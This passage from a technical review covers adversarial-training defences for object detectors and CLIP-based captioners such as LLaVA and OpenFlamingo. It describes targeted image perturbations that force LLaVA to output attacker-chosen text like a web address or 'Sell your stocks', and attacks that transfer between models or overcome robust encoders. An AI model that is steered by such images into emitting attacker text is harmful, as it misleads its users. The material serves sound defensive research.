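Li and colleagues say that the earlier work gave "a false sense of security". That is fair for AARD but too harsh for MTD and CWAT, which did protect the detector, though no better than plain adversarial training. Both also lowered the detector's score on clean pictures by about 20 points.

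### The recipe

This defence starts with a feature extractor already trained adversarially on ImageNet. Li and colleagues downloaded a ResNet-50 of this kind, attached the usual detection head, and trained the whole detector on adversarial images.

Making attacked pictures is normally the expensive part, because each one takes several gradient computations before the weights change at all. Li and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which gets two gradients from each backward pass, one for the weights and one for the pixels. It uses every batch of pictures four times in a row. Each time, it updates the weights and also the perturbation:

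δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL) )

The perturbation then carries over to the next batch. Since the training makes only a quarter as many passes through the data, it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Full adversarial training with ten attack steps per update was far slower and gave nearly the same result, 68.9 mAP on clean pictures and 32.4 under the attack on labels. Using each batch only twice gave a detector that was more accurate on clean pictures, at 75.7 mAP, but less robust to the attack, at 25.7.

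Finally, the recipe replaces stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the AdamW optimiser and sets the extractor's learning rate to a tenth of the head's. This is meant to preserve the extractor's existing robustness.

The pretraining itself takes three or four times as long as ordinary ImageNet training. A builder can avoid that cost by downloading public weights.

### How much the extractor contributes

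In the table above, the rise from 19.0 to 32.2 under the attack on labels reflects a new extractor, a new optimiser and a lower learning rate. The table below shows a separate experiment that isolates the effect of the extractor. The detectors in each pair of columns differ only in their starting weights, and all layers train at the full learning rate. Attacked scores are again for the attack on labels.

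| Starting weights | SGD, clean | SGD, attacked | AdamW, clean | AdamW, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 44.6 | 15.7 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary finished detector | 58.5 | 19.0 | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | 64.7 | 29.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |

With SGD, the robust weights added 10 to 13 points under attack and improved clean accuracy, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared with AdamW. It came back when Li and colleagues cut the extractor's learning rate to a tenth, which gave 32.2, or froze the extractor, which gave 30.0. Robust weights can therefore lose most of their value in fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning is adversarial. The experiment didn't include a detector with ordinary weights and the reduced rate, so it's hard to say exactly how much of the full recipe's gain comes from the extractor.

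Another comparison, by Li and colleagues, avoids this problem. It used two copies of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, that other groups had trained adversarially in different ways. One copy was 44.4% accurate on attacked ImageNet pictures and the other 48.8%. Under attack on COCO, Faster R-CNN scored 29.8 mAP when built on the weaker copy and 32.4 when built on the stronger one. Two other detectors scored two to three points higher with the stronger copy.

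The next table gives clean and attacked mAP on COCO for three detectors with ResNet-50. The attack again targets labels, but the budget is 4 levels and the IoU threshold is 0.5. FCOS predicts boxes in a single pass without reference boxes, and DN-DETR uses a transformer.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary weights | New recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
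| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The three heads work very differently but score within three points of one another under attack. This is good evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the extractor matters more than the head for robustness. The added robustness comes with a loss of 13 to 14 points on clean pictures. Most of the remaining errors under attack are missed objects and patches of background detected as objects, and performance is worst on small objects.

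Their proposed explanation is that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to stop it early. To test this, they split an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in two and trained only one half adversarially. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when the half nearest the pixels was adversarially trained and 9.9% when the other half was. The model was a classifier with no detection head, so the result is only indirect evidence about detectors.

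They also tested perturbations made on one robust detector against others, and found that a different head protected the target less than a different extractor did. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T fell to 36.3 mAP under perturbations made on FCOS with the same extractor, and to between 41.0 and 42.6 under those made on ResNet-50 detectors. But for DN-DETR with ResNet-50, perturbations from detectors with the same extractor design lowered the score by only one or two points more than the others did.

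All of these defences assume small changes spread over the whole picture, not a printed patch. In *PBCAT* (2025), an FCOS detector trained against small changes scored 28.1 points lower than one trained against patches when both faced an adversarial patch on photographs of pedestrians. *LipSSD* (2026) takes a different approach, using a single-pass detector whose design limits how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.

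### Why captions are harder to train on

Adversarial training needs a known correct output for each image. A classifier has one label per image, but a photograph of a surfer could have the caption "a surfer rides a wave" or "a man on a board in the ocean". Suppose the training loss is −log p(S | x + δ), where S is the first caption. The attack inside the training loop searches for a perturbation δ that makes S unlikely, and it can succeed by making the second caption more likely than S. The training step then penalizes the captioner for a correct description. A loss that accepted every correct caption would need a list of them all, and no dataset has one.

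A builder can sidestep this by training the extractor alone. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which uses no captions or labels. It keeps a fixed copy of the original CLIP image encoder, f₀, and trains a second copy, f:

minimise over f:  average over pictures x of [ max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² ]

For each picture x, training uses ten PGD steps to search for the altered picture z whose features have moved furthest from the original ones, then pulls those features back. Since z can be x itself, the loss also keeps the features of clean pictures close to CLIP's. A captioner built on CLIP can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. The invertible network that Chaturvedi and Garain tested was not trained to keep its features stable in this way.

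FARE training takes two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version against attacks that change each pixel value by up to 2 levels, and another against changes of up to 4.

The main alternative, TeCoA (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023), uses labels, training CLIP to match attacked ImageNet pictures with sentences such as "a photo of a dog". Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this. First, training on a fixed list of categories can distort the features that other descriptions depend on. Second, TeCoA's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector. If training doubled the length, the loss would stay the same, but a captioner would receive feature values twice as large as those it was trained on.

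FARE's loss controls both the length and the direction of the feature vector. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between a picture and any text can change by at most 2/‖f₀(x)‖ times the distance the feature vector moves. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

Later methods try to improve the text instead of dropping it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the category names with detailed captions, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to create training attacks that still work when the wording changes slightly. Both reduce the dependence on one sentence but don't remove it.

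### Caption scores with and without an attack

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two systems that connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model, and changed nothing else. Their attack uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and tries several of the human captions for each picture. Each cell in the table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, multiplied by 100, first for clean pictures and then for attacks with budgets of 2 and 4 levels.

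| Encoder | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 79.7 / 1.5 / 1.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2 levels | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 73.5 / 31.6 / 21.2 |
| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 79.1 / 34.2 / 19.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 66.9 / 28.5 / 21.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 74.1 / 30.9 / 22.8 |

The stronger FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's clean score by about 11% but raised its score under the larger attack from 3.1 to 40.9, a large gain for a component that a builder can simply swap in. LLaVA still lost about 60% of its score under that attack, so the term "robust" somewhat overstates the protection the encoder gives.

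Robust encoders made it much harder to force a chosen sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six target texts, including a web address and "Sell your stocks", on 25 pictures each. All 150 attempts succeeded at both budgets with the original CLIP, but none succeeded with the encoders trained at 4 levels, even after 10,000 steps per attempt.

Attacks also transferred between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA when both used the original CLIP. Pictures made to attack OpenFlamingo, with a budget of 4 levels, lowered LLaVA's CIDEr to 25.5, and pictures made to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. The two systems have different language models and connecting layers, so the attacks most likely transferred through the shared frozen encoder. When the target used FARE instead, the same pictures did almost no damage, and LLaVA scored 108.8. However, an attacker who knew about the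 swap would compute the perturbation on FARE's public weights, and the earlier table is a better guide to the damage that could do.

Robust encoders also reduce performance on tasks other than captioning. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the stronger FARE encoder for zero-shot classification, average accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, and accuracy on satellite pictures fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also became more likely to misjudge which objects a picture contained. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust CLIP encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests of natural variation in pictures.

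### Stronger attacks on robust encoders

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested LLaVA again with larger budgets and more encoders. One attack lowers the probability of a single human caption. A stronger attack tries several captions in turn, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the pictures on which it failed. The table gives CIDEr on 500 COCO pictures.

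| Encoder | Clean | One caption, 4 levels | One caption, 8 levels | Several captions, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 77.3 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXL-G, web pictures with text, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 95.5 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L, web pictures with text only | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

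FARE's score fell from 48.6 to 17.9 when the attack became stronger. This is probably partly because an image can have many correct captions, so a captioner attacked on one caption can still produce another good one. A defence that looks strong against a single-caption attack may therefore only have been tested against a weak attack. Targeted attacks, which FARE had resisted at 4 levels, also mostly succeeded at 8.

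Like FARE, several successors adjust CLIP's encoder separately, and their gains look modest. *AdPO* (2025) trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean pictures over outputs on attacked ones, but in the re-test it was about as limited as FARE under the stronger attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average gain of 1.8 CIDEr points over FARE at 8 levels. *LORE* (2025) criticises FARE for having no explicit way to balance robustness against accuracy.

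The AdvXL encoders did far better. Their creators trained them adversarially on a huge set of image-text pairs from the web, and AdvXL-CLIP-L lost almost no performance on clean images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* attributes FARE's weakness to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's features. That may be right, but FARE was also trained for only two passes over ImageNet, so the amount of adversarial training could explain much of the gap.

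The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 is the most relevant network for systems built on ImageNet classifiers, and its result is disappointing. However, it did give LLaVA some protection, and it is smaller than the other networks as well as being trained without text, so the same source goes too far in concluding that robustness learned from pictures alone doesn't carry over to captioning. A large encoder trained adversarially on pictures alone would be a fairer test.

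Attackers can also get around an encoder's robustness by using a different type of attack. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested universal perturbations and patches against an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet, with a classifier on top. Adversarial training slightly weakened the perturbations, but making them stronger restored their effect. The training had no effect on the patches.

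### Whether the robustness survives a new head

Freezing a robust extractor and training a new head in the ordinary way can keep much of the protection. The AdvXL results are an example, because LLaVA's usual training updates the language model and the connecting layer but not the encoder. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary networks, whose vulnerability on ImageNet closely predicted their vulnerability on other datasets with a new linear head.

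Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network is much riskier than freezing the extractor, because it can remove almost all of the robustness. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adapted classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet to new datasets, with and without further adversarial training. On Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, a Swin transformer with a frozen extractor and an adversarially trained linear head reached 54.5% accuracy under attack. Ordinary training of the head gave about 87% of that robustness, which implies roughly 47% accuracy. With full fine-tuning, the corresponding share was 1%.

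Freezing the extractor isn't always better. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures look very different from ImageNet's, the frozen extractor was less accurate on clean pictures and had no clear advantage under attack. A robust head also can't make up for an ordinary extractor. When Hua and colleagues adversarially trained only a linear head on ordinary frozen features, accuracy under attack stayed below 5% on both datasets.

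Adversarial training of a whole captioner seems to depend on the extractor in the same way. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, training LLaVA on attacked pictures with the original CLIP encoder nearly halved its average caption score on clean pictures and left its score at zero under the stronger attack. With AdvXL-CLIP-L instead, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5, so training on human captions can help once the features are stable. Letting the encoder change during training lowered that score to 35.1. Li and colleagues had seen the same kind of loss in detectors when they trained a robust extractor too fast.

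None of these experiments covers the ordinary case, in which a developer downloads a robust extractor and fine-tunes it on clean images for detection or captioning. Li and colleagues always fine-tuned adversarially, and Hua and colleagues tested only classifiers. For systems that fine-tune their encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after all other training. That would avoid later fine-tuning, which might erase the robustness, but their experiments use only systems with frozen encoders.
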